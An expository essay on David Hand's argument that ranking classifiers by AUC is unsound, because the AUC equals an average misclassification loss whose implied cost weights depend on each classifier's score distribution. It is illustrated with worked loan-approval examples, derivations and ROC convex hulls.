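# Why the AUC is unsound for comparing classifiers: the costs it implies depend on each classifier's scores

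## What does the AUC measure, and why is it used to compare classifiers?

Statisticians, medical researchers, lenders and machine-learning researchers use the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, to grade classifiers. A two-class classifier sorts cases, such as loan applications or chest X-rays, into two classes. An AUC of 1 means that the classifier separates the classes perfectly, and an AUC of 0.5 means that it does no better than a coin toss. People choosing between classifiers commonly pick the one with the highest AUC. David Hand argued in *Measuring classifier performance* (2009) that this practice is unsound. He showed that ranking classifiers by AUC amounts to making a different assumption for each classifier about how bad one kind of error is compared with the other.

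*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces the ROC plot to work on radar signals in the early 1950s, which is where the name "receiver operating characteristic" comes from. Psychologists borrowed the plot to study perception, and radiologists followed, since spotting a blurry tumour on an X-ray is also a problem of detecting a signal. Psychophysicists began summarising the curve by its area in the 1960s, and the practice caught on in medicine. Machine-learning researchers took it up from 1989 onwards. Several popular methods of that period produced scores that were poor estimates of probability but still put cases in a good order, and the AUC depends only on the order.

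### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Most classifiers first give each case a score. Class 1 is the class the user is looking for, class 0 is the other, and a higher score means that class 1 is more likely. For a lender who wants to find applicants who will repay, repayers are class 1 and defaulters are class 0. The lender picks a threshold $t$ and approves everyone who scores above it. Approving a defaulter is a false positive, and refusing someone who would have repaid is a false negative.

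The true positive rate is the share of class 1 that scores above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of class 0 that does. Neither rate depends on the mix of repayers and defaulters among applicants. The class proportions, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$, describe that mix as the shares of the two classes in the whole population. Let $F_0(t)$ and $F_1(t)$ be the shares of class 0 and class 1 with a score of $t$ or less. The true positive rate is then $1 - F_1(t)$ and the false positive rate is $1 - F_0(t)$.

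An ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. *One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) gives an example with ten loan applicants, five who would repay and five who would default. Model A scores them, and the lender lowers the threshold past one applicant at a time. Each accepted repayer moves the curve up by a fifth, and each accepted defaulter moves it right by a fifth.

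| Applicants approved | Last one approved | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | repays | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | defaults | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | repays | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | repays | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | repays | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 6 | defaults | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 7 | repays | 0.4 | 1 |
| 8 | defaults | 0.6 | 1 |
| 9 | defaults | 0.8 | 1 |
| 10 | defaults | 1 | 1 |

A perfect model would rank all five repayers first, so its curve would run straight up the left edge and then along the top. Random scores give the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) on average.

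### The area, computed twice

The area under Model A's curve consists of five columns, one for each step to the right, and each is 0.2 wide. Their heights are 0.2, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 4, so the AUC is 4 × 0.2 = 0.80.

The second method counts correctly ordered pairs instead of using the curve. Five repayers and five defaulters make 25 pairs of one repayer and one defaulter. The top-ranked repayer outscores all five defaulters, the next three repayers outscore four each, and the last outscores three. That gives 5 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 20 correctly ordered pairs out of 25, or 0.80 again. The AUC is the chance that a random class 1 case outscores a random class 0 case. A tie counts as half a correct pair and appears on the plot as a diagonal step. Statisticians call this quantity the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon statistic, used in a standard test of whether one group tends to have larger values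 than another.

With continuous scores the pair count becomes an integral. Take a class 1 case with score $s$. The chance that a random class 0 case scores below it is $F_0(s)$. Average that over all class 1 cases, whose scores have density $f_1$, and the result is

$$\text{AUC} = \int F_0(s)\, f_1(s)\, ds.$$

Starting from the class 0 cases instead gives $\int (1 - F_1(s))\, f_0(s)\, ds$, which has the same value. It is the average true positive rate when every false positive rate from 0 to 1 has equal weight. This is the average taken over Model A's five columns. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) describes the weights as a peculiar choice, uniform along the false positive rate but generally not along the threshold. They are also peculiar for a lender, because the part of the curve where 80% to 100% of defaulters get loans counts as much as the part where 0% to 20% do,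 and a lender operating in the first part would go out of business.

Hand mentions another interpretation of the AUC that suits screening. If an organisation will accept some share of the population, and every share is equally likely, the average true positive rate is $\pi_1/2 + \pi_0\,\text{AUC}$. For Model A, this is 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.65.

Bankers usually quote the Gini coefficient, $2\,\text{AUC} - 1$, which is twice the area between the ROC curve and the diagonal. It is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect separation, and Model A's is 0.60. Because the Gini coefficient is a linear rescaling of the AUC, it ranks classifiers in the same order, and comparing classifiers by it has the same problems.

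### What an error costs

The ROC curve displays all the trade-offs open to the lender. Which one to take depends on what the errors cost. Hand's set-up is the usual one. Correct decisions cost nothing, a false positive costs $c_0$ and a false negative costs $c_1$, however far the score lay from the threshold. Doubling both costs does not change the best threshold, so only their ratio matters, and a single number can carry it. That number is the cost proportion,

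$$c = \frac{c_0}{c_0 + c_1},$$

the cost of a false positive divided by the summed costs of the two errors. A value near 1 means that false positives are by far the worse mistake. At threshold $t$, false positives make up a share $\pi_0(1 - F_0(t))$ of all cases, and each one costs $c$. False negatives make up a share $\pi_1 F_1(t)$, and each one costs $1 - c$. Adding the two products gives the misclassification loss,

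$$\pi_1 F_1(t)\,(1 - c) + \pi_0\big(1 - F_0(t)\big)\,c.$$

If a default costs the lender 900 dollars and turning away a good customer forgoes 100 dollars of profit, then $c$ = 0.9. With Model A, approving the top five applicants gives a loss of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, in units of 1,000 dollars per applicant. Approving only the top one gives 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, which is Model A's minimum loss at $c$ = 0.9. The costs might be reversed for a lender with solid collateral and customers who come back for years, so that $c$ = 0.1. With the same model and applicants, this change in costs moves the best threshold from approving one person to approving seven, at a loss of 0.02.

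If the score is calibrated, the lender can find the best threshold without searching. A score is calibrated when it equals the true share of class 1 among the cases that receive it, so 80% of the applicants who score 0.8 repay. Approving an applicant with calibrated score $s$ costs 900 × (1 − $s$) dollars on average, and refusing costs 100 × $s$. These costs are equal at $s$ = 0.9, which is $c$. In general, the best threshold on a calibrated score is $c$.

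Flores and colleagues prove this from the loss formula. At the minimum the derivative with respect to $t$ is zero, so $c\,\pi_0 f_0(t) = (1 - c)\,\pi_1 f_1(t)$, and rearranging gives

$$c = \frac{\pi_1 f_1(t)}{\pi_0 f_0(t) + \pi_1 f_1(t)}.$$

The right-hand side is the share of cases scoring exactly $t$ that belong to class 1. For a calibrated score, this share equals $t$. If the score is uncalibrated but the share still rises with it, the best threshold is the score at which the share reaches $c$.

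### Why people want one number, and why this one

All of this is easy for someone who knows $c$, but Hand thinks hardly anyone does. The relative cost of a bad loan depends on future economic conditions, and medical costs are even harder to determine. Flores and colleagues describe an open disagreement among experts over how high a woman's estimated risk of breast cancer must be before doctors may offer her the drug tamoxifen. Older standards set the threshold at 1.66%, the US Preventive Services Task Force sets it at 3%, and many authors use 2%. By the rule above, a threshold of 1.66% implies that failing to treat a woman who will develop cancer is about 59 times as bad as treating one who will not, while a threshold of 3% implies about 32 times.

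One option is to treat both errors as equally bad. With $c$ = 1/2 the loss is half the error rate, so anyone who ranks classifiers by accuracy at a chosen threshold has made this assumption, usually without meaning to. Hand considers the assumption almost certainly inappropriate in real problems, because people adopt it for convenience rather than after considering how severe the errors are.

The other option is to summarise performance over all thresholds, and the AUC is by far the most popular such summary. Hand himself once praised it, in Hand and Till's *A Simple Generalisation of the Area Under the ROC Curve* (2001), because it "side-steps the need to specify the costs" of the different errors. That paper also extended it to problems with more than two classes. Even in the 2009 critique, Hand grants it real merits. It is a single number, so comparison is simple. It has no parameter for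 the user to choose, so two researchers with the same scores get the same value, and neither can tune the measure to favour one classifier. It also stays the same under any transformation that keeps the scores in order, so a researcher can compare a model that outputs probabilities with one that outputs points on an arbitrary scale.

Researchers still give these reasons for using the AUC. *PaperScorer* (2026), which presents a system for predicting whether a conference will accept a paper, uses it alongside accuracy because users may apply the model to other conferences or years, where nobody can retune the threshold. *RadSight* (2026), on AI systems that interpret radiology images, makes it the primary metric for detecting anomalies. In one of its comparisons, overall accuracy fell from 83.75% to 71.65% while the models' ability to tell diseased from healthy cases stayed stable. It is fair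 to object that accuracy at one threshold depends on where the threshold is set as well as on how well the model ranks the cases, and the AUC does avoid this problem.

Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At CHIL, a conference on machine learning for health, 78.8% of the papers with binary classifiers reported the AUC and 33.6% reported accuracy. Accuracy was the most commonly reported measure at ICML, a general machine-learning conference (55.8%), and at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability (61.3%). The researchers checked only a handful of papers by hand, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap at CHIL is too wide for that to matter much. Tran and Nguyen, who work at the Vietnamese lender Mcredit, write in *How High Does Your Gini Need to Be?* (2026) that lenders "almost universally" evaluate credit scorecards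 with the Gini coefficient.

### When two ROC curves cross

Baranovski's lender has a second model, Model B, which ranks the same ten applicants in a different order: three repayers, three defaulters, a repayer, a defaulter, a repayer, a defaulter. It orders 18 of the 25 pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.72, compared with 0.80 for Model A.

At a false positive rate of 0, where no defaulters are accepted, Model B has a true positive rate of 0.6 and Model A only 0.2. The two curves meet at a false positive rate of 0.2, and beyond that Model A's is higher until both reach a true positive rate of 1. Two ROC curves cross when each classifier has the higher true positive rate over some range of false positive rates.

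If one curve were on or above the other everywhere, the choice would be easy, because the upper classifier's minimum loss would be no greater at any value of $c$. When the curves cross, the better model depends on $c$, and the model with the larger area can do worse at the thresholds the lender will use. *Two Numbers Are Better Than One* (2025), a conference abstract on retail banking, recommends a second number alongside the AUC because the AUC can miss differences in the curves' shape.

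ROC curves also often cross. Hand points out that developers tend to improve a classifier in small steps, so most comparisons are between similar models, which rarely dominate one another. He cites a 1998 study by Provost and colleagues, who compared a variety of classifiers on ten datasets and found that a single classifier dominated the rest on only one of them.

Users of the AUC have long known that ROC curves can cross, which is a problem for any single number that summarises a whole curve. Hand distinguishes this problem from the 2009 objection, which concerns the weights inside the AUC. If the lender always sets the threshold that minimises loss, the AUC is a linear function of the average minimum loss over a range of values of $c$, and the classifier's own scores determine the weight on each value. A lender who compares Model A with Model B by AUC therefore weighs bad loans against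 lost customers differently for each model.

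## How can the AUC be written as an average of misclassification losses?

Hand links the AUC to the average minimum loss in four steps. He finds the best threshold for each cost proportion $c$, averages the minimum loss over $c$, rewrites this as an average over thresholds, and then chooses the weighting of thresholds that makes it a linear function of the AUC.

### The best threshold for each cost proportion

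Setting the derivative of the misclassification loss to zero, as before, shows that the best threshold $T$ for a given $c$ satisfies

$$c(T) = \frac{\pi_1 f_1(T)}{\pi_0 f_0(T) + \pi_1 f_1(T)}.$$

The right-hand side is the share of class 1 among cases that score exactly $T$. A lender who knows $c$ solves this equation for the threshold. Hand also uses it in reverse, to find the cost proportion for which a given threshold $T$ is the best choice. If 70% of the applicants who score exactly 600 points repay, then 600 is the best threshold for lenders with $c$ = 0.7 and for no others.

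The densities $f_0$ and $f_1$ depend on the classifier's scores, so the function $c(T)$ does too. In an example from Baranovski, a lender who requires a 90% chance of repayment accepts six in ten applicants with one model and four in ten with another.

Hand's main derivation makes two assumptions. The first is that the user sets the threshold that minimises the loss, whatever $c$ turns out to be; setting thresholds in some other way gives a different average. The second is that the map between $c$ and $T$ is one-to-one, which requires the share of class 1 to rise smoothly and strictly with the score. If the share dips somewhere, the equation above can have several solutions, and some of them are local maxima of the loss. Hand later drops the second assumption.

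### Averaging the minimum loss

Let $w(c)$ be a cost distribution, a weighting over the values of $c$. The expected minimum loss is

$$L = \int_0^1 \Big\{ c\,\pi_0\,\big(1 - F_0(T(c))\big) + (1 - c)\,\pi_1\,F_1(T(c)) \Big\}\, w(c)\, dc.$$

The expression in braces is the minimum loss at $c$, and $w(c)$ represents the user's beliefs about costs. A bank that thinks missing a fraud is worse than blocking an honest payment would put most of the weight on values of $c$ below 1/2. A bank that knew its costs exactly would put all the weight on one value. Hand also lets $w$ reflect the sum of the two costs, giving more weight to values of $c$ where that sum tends to be larger, because errors matter more there.

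As $c$ runs from 0 to 1, the best threshold runs over all the scores, so one can take the same average over thresholds. Replace $c$ by $c(T)$ and $dc$ by $c'(T)\,dT$:

$$L = \int \Big\{ c(T)\,\pi_0\,(1 - F_0(T)) + (1 - c(T))\,\pi_1\,F_1(T) \Big\}\, W(T)\, dT, \qquad W(T) = w(c(T))\, c'(T).$$

The factor $c'(T)$ accounts for how quickly the cost proportion changes with the threshold. Where the share of class 1 rises steeply with the score, a narrow range of thresholds covers a wide range of cost proportions, so those thresholds get more weight.

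For a single classifier, $w$ and $W$ express the same beliefs on two scales. The conversion between them uses $c(T)$, which depends on the classifier, so the same $w$ gives a different $W$ for each classifier, and vice versa. In 2005 Hand proposed putting one fixed weight function on the scores of every classifier. In 2009 he wrote that this did not go far enough, since equal weights on scores still translate into unequal weights on costs.

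### The weight that gives the AUC

Now choose

$$W(T) = \pi_0 f_0(T) + \pi_1 f_1(T).$$

This is the classifier's score distribution over the whole population. It is also the denominator of $c(T)$, so two products simplify:

$$c(T)\,W(T) = \pi_1 f_1(T), \qquad (1 - c(T))\,W(T) = \pi_0 f_0(T).$$

Substituting them into $L$ removes the costs altogether:

$$L = \pi_0 \pi_1 \left\{ \int (1 - F_0(T))\, f_1(T)\, dT + \int F_1(T)\, f_0(T)\, dT \right\}.$$

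The first integral is the chance that a random class 0 case outscores a random class 1 case. The second integral is the same chance, computed by starting from the class 0 case. Each is therefore $1 - \text{AUC}$, and

$$L = 2\,\pi_0 \pi_1\,(1 - \text{AUC}), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{L}{2\,\pi_0 \pi_1}.$$

The formula gives the correct loss for both a perfect and a useless classifier. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1 and an expected loss of 0. A useless classifier has an AUC of 0.5, so the formula gives $L = \pi_0 \pi_1$. The direct calculation agrees. The share of class 1 is $\pi_1$ at every score, so all the weight is on $c = \pi_1$, and assigning everyone to class 0 gives a loss of $(1 - \pi_1)\,\pi_1 = \pi_0 \pi_1$.

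All classifiers compared on one population share the same $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$, so ranking them by AUC gives the same order as ranking them by $L$ from lowest to highest. In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) defend the AUC. They follow the same steps and get $4\pi_0\pi_1(1 - \text{AUC})$, with an extra factor of 2 because they double the loss scale to match the error rate when costs are equal. They accept the algebra but dispute the assumption that users always find the best threshold.

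Translated back to costs, the chosen weight becomes the implied cost distribution,

$$w_G(c) = \Big\{ \pi_0 f_0(T(c)) + \pi_1 f_1(T(c)) \Big\} \left| \frac{dT(c)}{dc} \right|.$$

To draw a value of $c$ from this distribution, we pick a case at random from the population and set $c$ to the share of class 1 among cases with the same score. This procedure does not use the actual misclassification costs.

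For any single classifier, many other cost distributions would give the same expected loss, so the AUC value alone does not determine $w_G$. Unlike those alternatives, $w_G$ comes from a single rule that reproduces the AUC for every classifier. The rule depends on the classifier's score distribution, and Hand notes that, except in some special artificial cases, it is impossible to average over a uniform false positive rate, as the AUC does, while using the same cost distribution for all classifiers.

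Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, credit Hilden with noting in 1991 that the AUC was unsuitable. Hand did not know of Hilden's work when he wrote his own paper.

### The short version for calibrated scores

If the scores are calibrated, the best threshold for $c$ is $c$ itself, and the change of variable disappears. Hand and Anagnostopoulos start from the minimum loss

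$$L(c) = c\,\pi_0\,(1 - F_0(c)) + (1 - c)\,\pi_1\,F_1(c).$$

Let $f(c) = \pi_0 f_0(c) + \pi_1 f_1(c)$ be the score distribution. Calibration means that $c = \pi_1 f_1(c)/f(c)$, and substituting this into the average over $w(c)$ gives

$$L = \pi_0 \pi_1 \int \Big\{ f_1(c)\,(1 - F_0(c)) + f_0(c)\,F_1(c) \Big\}\, \frac{w(c)}{f(c)}\, dc.$$

Setting $w(c) = f(c)$ makes the fraction equal to 1, which again leaves $2\pi_0\pi_1(1 - \text{AUC})$. The implied cost distribution is the classifier's score distribution.

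A classifier with evenly spread scores makes a good test case. Suppose that the two classes are equally common and that the calibrated scores are uniform between 0 and 1. Then $f_1(s) = 2s$ and $f_0(s) = 2(1 - s)$, so $F_1(c) = c^2$ and $1 - F_0(c) = (1 - c)^2$. The minimum loss at $c$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,(1 - c)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - c)\,c^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,(1 - c),$$

and its average over a uniform $c$ is 1/12. The identity then gives an AUC of 1 − 2/12 = 5/6, and integrating $F_0 f_1$ directly gives 5/6 as well. For this one classifier, the AUC corresponds to an average loss with equal weight on every cost proportion. A weaker classifier whose calibrated scores bunch around 0.5 has an AUC that corresponds to mostly near-equal costs. Both AUCs are correct, but they are averages over different problems.

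Flores and colleagues call the identity "Hand's Theorem" and prove it for calibrated scores. In their version, one picks a random case, uses its score as the cost proportion, computes the minimum loss at that proportion, and averages over cases. They call calibration a strong assumption and warn that real classifiers often violate it, but Hand's longer derivation does not require it. In *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) use the calibrated scale only for convenience, replacing each score with the share of class 1 among the cases that receive it. If that share rises strictly with the score, the replacement keeps the cases in the same order, so the AUC does not change.

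Calibration matters to a user who takes the scores at face value. If a classifier outputs 0.4 where the true share of class 1 is 0.2, a lender with $c$ = 0.3 who approves everyone scoring above 0.3 will approve people who should be refused, and will lose more than the minimum. Hand's identity gives the loss of a lender who has found the best threshold, by recalibrating the scores or by searching, so it doesn't measure the loss of someone who trusts miscalibrated scores.

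A third reading of the same average uses class proportions. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, interpret the AUC of a calibrated classifier as its accuracy averaged over populations with different shares of sick and healthy patients. (Their printed formula has an extra factor of one half, which would give a perfect classifier an AUC of 0.5.) A population in which class 0 has share $c$ plays the same role as a cost proportion of $c$ with balanced classes. The model's scores on a hypothetical balanced dataset determine the distribution of populations in the average, which the paper describes as a by-product of the model that no user specified. A hospital evaluating a model across its own clinics would have no reason to choose those populations.

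### Corners and dents in real ROC curves

ROC curves drawn from test data are staircases, so the map from $c$ to $T$ is never one-to-one. It fails in two ways, and both occur when Baranovski's Model A, which has an AUC of 0.80, ranks ten loan applicants.

At a corner, one threshold is best for a range of cost proportions. Model A's top five applicants include four of the five repayers and one of the five defaulters. Approving exactly these five is the best policy for every $c$ between 0.5 and 0.75.

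In a dent, a threshold is not best for any $c$. No lender should approve exactly three applicants under Model A, because the fourth is a repayer and approving him or her adds no defaulter. Approving two is also wrong for everyone. The second applicant defaults, so a lender who worries about defaults should stop at one, and a lender who worries less should go on to five. According to *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018), curves estimated from data usually have dents like these. (Readers who look this up will meet a muddle over words. Machine-learning researchers call a curve without dents convex and mathematicians call it concave.)

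Hand deals with dents by replacing the curve with its convex hull, the upper boundary that joins only those thresholds that are best for some $c$. Each straight piece of the hull runs between two such thresholds, $T_L$ and $T_U$, and corresponds to the single cost proportion at which they tie:

$$c = \frac{\pi_1\,\big(F_1(T_U) - F_1(T_L)\big)}{\pi_0\,\big(F_0(T_U) - F_0(T_L)\big) + \pi_1\,\big(F_1(T_U) - F_1(T_L)\big)}.$$

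This is the share of class 1 among all the cases that score between the two thresholds. It is the old formula for $c(T)$, with a group of cases in place of a single score. Model A's hull has four pieces:

| Applicants, from the top | Repayers among them | Cost proportion $c$ | Share of all applicants | Minimum loss at $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 of 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2nd to 5th | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
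| 6th and 7th | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 8th to 10th | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The expected minimum loss, with each piece weighted by its share of applicants, is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06. Putting Model A's AUC into the identity gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.10, not 0.06. The area under the hull, AUCH, is 0.88, which gives the correct loss, 0.5 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.06. For curves with dents, the identity therefore holds for AUCH, not AUC. Flach and colleagues note in a footnote that, strictly speaking, Hand derived a linear relationship between AUCH and expected minimum loss. The two areas can differ substantially in small samples. Flach and colleagues' example, with twelve cases, has an AUC of 0.75 and an AUCH of 0.84.

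A lender can achieve the performance on the hull by picking at random between the two thresholds at the ends of a straight piece, as Hand describes. A more common method is isotonic regression, which finds the increasing function of the score that best fits the class labels. The standard algorithm for it, called pool adjacent violators, starts with each case as its own group. Whenever a group has a larger share of class 1 than the group ranked above it, the algorithm merges the two and gives every member the pooled share as a new score. On Model A it produces the scores 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, which are the cost proportions in the table. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, proved that the ROC curve after isotonic regression is always the convex hull of the original curve.

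Their theorem lets the short version of the derivation apply to the hull, because the new scores are calibrated on the data used to fit them. The implied cost distribution is therefore again the distribution of scores. Anyone with a test set can see the costs behind an AUCH by running isotonic regression and plotting a histogram of the output. However, *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) explains that a curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be free of dents even when the scores are badly calibrated.

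For Model A, the histogram consists of spikes with heights 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 at $c$ = 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. For Model B, which ranks the same ten applicants differently, the spikes have heights 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 at $c$ = 0, 1/3 and 1. More than half of Model B's weight is on a cost proportion that has no weight under Model A. Hand gives an artificial pair of ROC curves with an area of 0.75 each, where one implies a weight of about 0.7 on equal costs ($c$ = 0.5) and the other implies a weight of zero there.

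Hand also criticizes the AUC for the spikes, since hardly anyone believes that only a handful of cost ratios are possible. This objection seems weaker than his main one, because the spikes arise from the curve for a finite test set having finitely many steps, and a smoothed curve would give a smooth distribution. But smoothing would not make the distribution the same for every classifier, and Hand says that the problem does not depend on the shape of the curve.

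The hull can also make a classifier look better than it will be on new cases. In a small sample, some dents in the ROC curve are due to chance, and the hull removes them using the same data that revealed them. With only ten applicants, Model A's improvement from 0.80 to 0.88 is not a reliable forecast.

### Two classifiers worked through

It is easier to see what the identity does with two classifiers that have no dents or miscalibration. In this example, 50 of 100 applicants repay and 50 default. Classifier X sorts them into two groups of equal size, and classifier Y sorts them into a smaller group of certain defaulters and a larger mixed group.

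| Classifier | Score | Applicants | Repayers | Defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| X | 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Y | 0.704 | 71 | 50 | 21 |
| Y | 0 | 29 | 0 | 29 |

Both classifiers are calibrated, since 40/50 = 0.8, 10/50 = 0.2 and 50/71 ≈ 0.704. There are 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of a repayer and a defaulter. X orders 40 × 40 = 1,600 of them correctly and ties 800, so counting each tie as half, its AUC is (1,600 + 400)/2,500 = 0.80. Y orders 50 × 29 = 1,450 correctly and ties 50 × 21 = 1,050, so its AUC is (1,450 + 525)/2,500 = 0.79. Someone choosing by AUC would pick X.

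Each ROC curve has a single corner, at a false positive rate of 0.2 and a true positive rate of 0.8 for X, and at 0.42 and 1 for Y. Neither curve has a dent, so AUC and AUCH are equal and the table gives the implied cost distributions directly. X's distribution has half its weight on $c$ = 0.2, where refusing a good customer is four times as bad as approving a defaulter, and half on $c$ = 0.8, where the ratio is reversed. Y's distribution has a weight of 0.29 on $c$ = 0, where approving a defaulter costs nothing, and 0.71 on $c$ = 0.704, where it costs about 2.4 times as much as losing a good customer. The two distributions have no value of $c$ in common.

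The lender has three sensible policies with either classifier: approve everyone, approve only the high-scoring group, or approve no one. Approving everyone costs $0.5c$ and approving no one costs $0.5(1 - c)$, whichever classifier the lender has bought. Approving the high-scoring group costs $c \times 0.5 \times 0.2 + (1 - c) \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ with X, at every $c$. With Y it costs $c \times 0.5 \times 0.42 = 0.21c$, since Y's high-scoring group contains all the repayers. The minimum loss is the smallest of the three costs:

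| Cost proportion $c$ | Minimum loss, X | Minimum loss, Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.042 |
| 0.704 | 0.100 | 0.148 |
| 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Hand's formula holds for both classifiers. X's expected minimum loss under its own implied distribution is 0.5 × 0.100 + 0.5 × 0.100 = 0.100, and the formula gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.100. Y's expected minimum loss under its own distribution is 0.29 × 0 + 0.71 × 0.148 = 0.105, and the formula gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.79) = 0.105.

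Comparing the AUCs therefore amounts to comparing 0.100 with 0.105, two averages over different costs. Here is what happens when the lender applies one cost distribution to both classifiers:

| Cost distribution | Expected loss, X | Expected loss, Y | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by X | 0.100 | 0.071 | Y |
| Implied by Y | 0.071 | 0.105 | X |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.080 | 0.074 | Y |

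Y is clearly better under X's implied costs, and X is clearly better under Y's. The AUC comparison takes one number from each of those rows. The value 0.071 appears twice because the average loss is the same whichever classifier supplies the costs. At cost $c$, the minimum loss of a calibrated classifier with score $S$ is the mean of $\min(c, S)$, minus $c\,\pi_1$. Averaging this over another calibrated classifier's scores $S'$ gives the mean of $\min(S, S')$ for independent draws, minus $\pi_1^2$, which is unchanged when $S$ and $S'$ are swapped.

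The values in the uniform row are the areas under the two minimum-loss curves. As $c$ goes from 0 to 1, X's minimum loss rises in a straight line to 0.1 at $c$ = 0.2, stays there until $c$ = 0.8 and falls in a straight line to 0. The area under this trapezoid is 0.1 × (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.080. Y's minimum loss rises to 0.148 at $c$ = 0.704 and falls to 0, forming a triangle with area 0.148/2 = 0.074. When both classifiers are averaged over the same costs in this way, Y has the lower loss, which reverses the order given by the AUC.

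A uniform distribution is only one choice, and a lender with different beliefs about $c$ could rightly prefer X. Y has the lower minimum loss at every $c$ between 0 and about 0.476, and X has the lower one from there to 0.8. Beyond 0.8, defaults are so expensive that the lender should refuse everyone, so neither classifier helps. A lender whose $c$ almost always falls between 0.5 and 0.8 should buy X, and would decide this from the costs of bad loans and lost customers, which don't depend on the classifier.

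## Why is it a fault if the costs change with the classifier?

A lender who compares classifiers X and Y by AUC is comparing X's average loss under one set of costs with Y's average loss under another. Nothing in the algebra makes this a mistake, and a committed user of the AUC could accept every line of the derivation and carry on. To call it a fault, Hand needs an argument about costs and measurement. The argument has four premises:

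1. How bad a false positive is compared with a false negative depends on the problem, and not on the classifier that made the error.
2. The same goes for uncertainty about the costs. Someone who is unsure of them has one set of beliefs, whichever classifier is under test.
3. Anyone who compares things must measure them with the same instrument, or with equivalent ones.
4. Read as an expected minimum loss, the AUC weights the cost proportions by each classifier's own score distribution, which differs from one classifier to the next.

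Anyone who compares AUCs as if they were losses has therefore measured each classifier with a different instrument.

### Costs, and beliefs about costs

Few people would deny that the costs of misclassification depend on the problem, not on the classifier. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) point out that telling a patient with stomach cancer that it is only indigestion does the same harm whether a logistic regression or a decision tree made the diagnosis. Hand notes in *Evaluating diagnostic tests* (2010) that if the harm did depend on the method, doctors could relieve suffering just by choosing a different test.

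One apparent exception is that some classifiers may be more expensive to run than others. Hand and Anagnostopoulos set this expense aside in their 2021 notes, which seems fair, because the user pays it for every case, right or wrong, and can add it to the loss without changing $c$. A harder case is a lender whose customers take a refusal better when someone can explain it. If a simple model is easier to explain than a neural network, the cost of a false negative does depend on the classifier. But the lender would have to learn this from customers, because the score distribution, which sets the weights in the AUC, contains no information about it.

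Hand illustrates the point about uncertainty with invented numbers. In his example, the implied cost distribution of a logistic regression puts a probability of 0.8 on $c$ = 0.1, and that of a tree classifier puts 0.2 there. At $c$ = 0.1, a false negative is nine times as bad as a false positive. Someone who compares the two by AUC is acting as if they were 80% sure of that nine-to-one ratio when evaluating the logistic regression and 20% sure when evaluating the tree. Classifiers X and Y are a more extreme case, since their implied distributions have no cost proportion in common.

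People can still disagree about costs. Hand and Anagnostopoulos's *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) argues that the right cost distribution depends on the problem and on the researcher's beliefs, and need only stay fixed for one researcher working on one problem. The experts who disagree about when to offer tamoxifen can each keep their own view of the costs, as long as they apply it to every model that predicts breast cancer.

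### Rulers

Hand compares using the AUC to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, and then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone. If Ann is 70 inches tall and Bob is 170 centimetres tall, Bob has the bigger number, but Ann is nearly 8 centimetres taller.

Anyone can convert between the two rulers by multiplying Ann's figure by 2.54. No such conversion exists for the AUC. The lender cannot work out from X's average loss of 0.100 under its own implied costs that its loss under Y's is 0.071, and has to go back to X's ROC curve and redo the average. The 2013 paper has a comparison that fits better, in which one person is weighed in grams, another's height is measured in centimetres, and the one with the larger number is called "larger".

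The notes from 2021 give another version of the argument in terms of scoring rules, the penalties used to train and assess probability estimates. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster minimises it on average by reporting the true probability, as with squared error and log loss. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen showed in 2005 that every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of misclassification losses over $c$. Squared error weights every $c$ equally, and log loss weights each $c$ by $1/(c(1-c))$, which is largest near 0 and 1. Changing the cost distribution therefore changes the scoring rule, so comparing classifiers by AUC is like assessing a neural network by log loss and a random forest by squared error, and then comparing the two figures.

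A defender of the AUC can reply that it measures the same thing for every classifier, namely the chance that a random class 1 case scores higher than a random class 0 case. This is true, and Hand doesn't dispute it. He and Anagnostopoulos call the AUC a coherent measure of how well a classifier separates the classes, and "perfectly valid" for uses other than measuring classification accuracy. A researcher who wants to know how well a blood marker orders patients by risk can report the AUC without assuming anything about costs. The 2010 paper also qualifies its criticism, saying that the AUC has a core theoretical weakness "at least when viewed from some perspectives".

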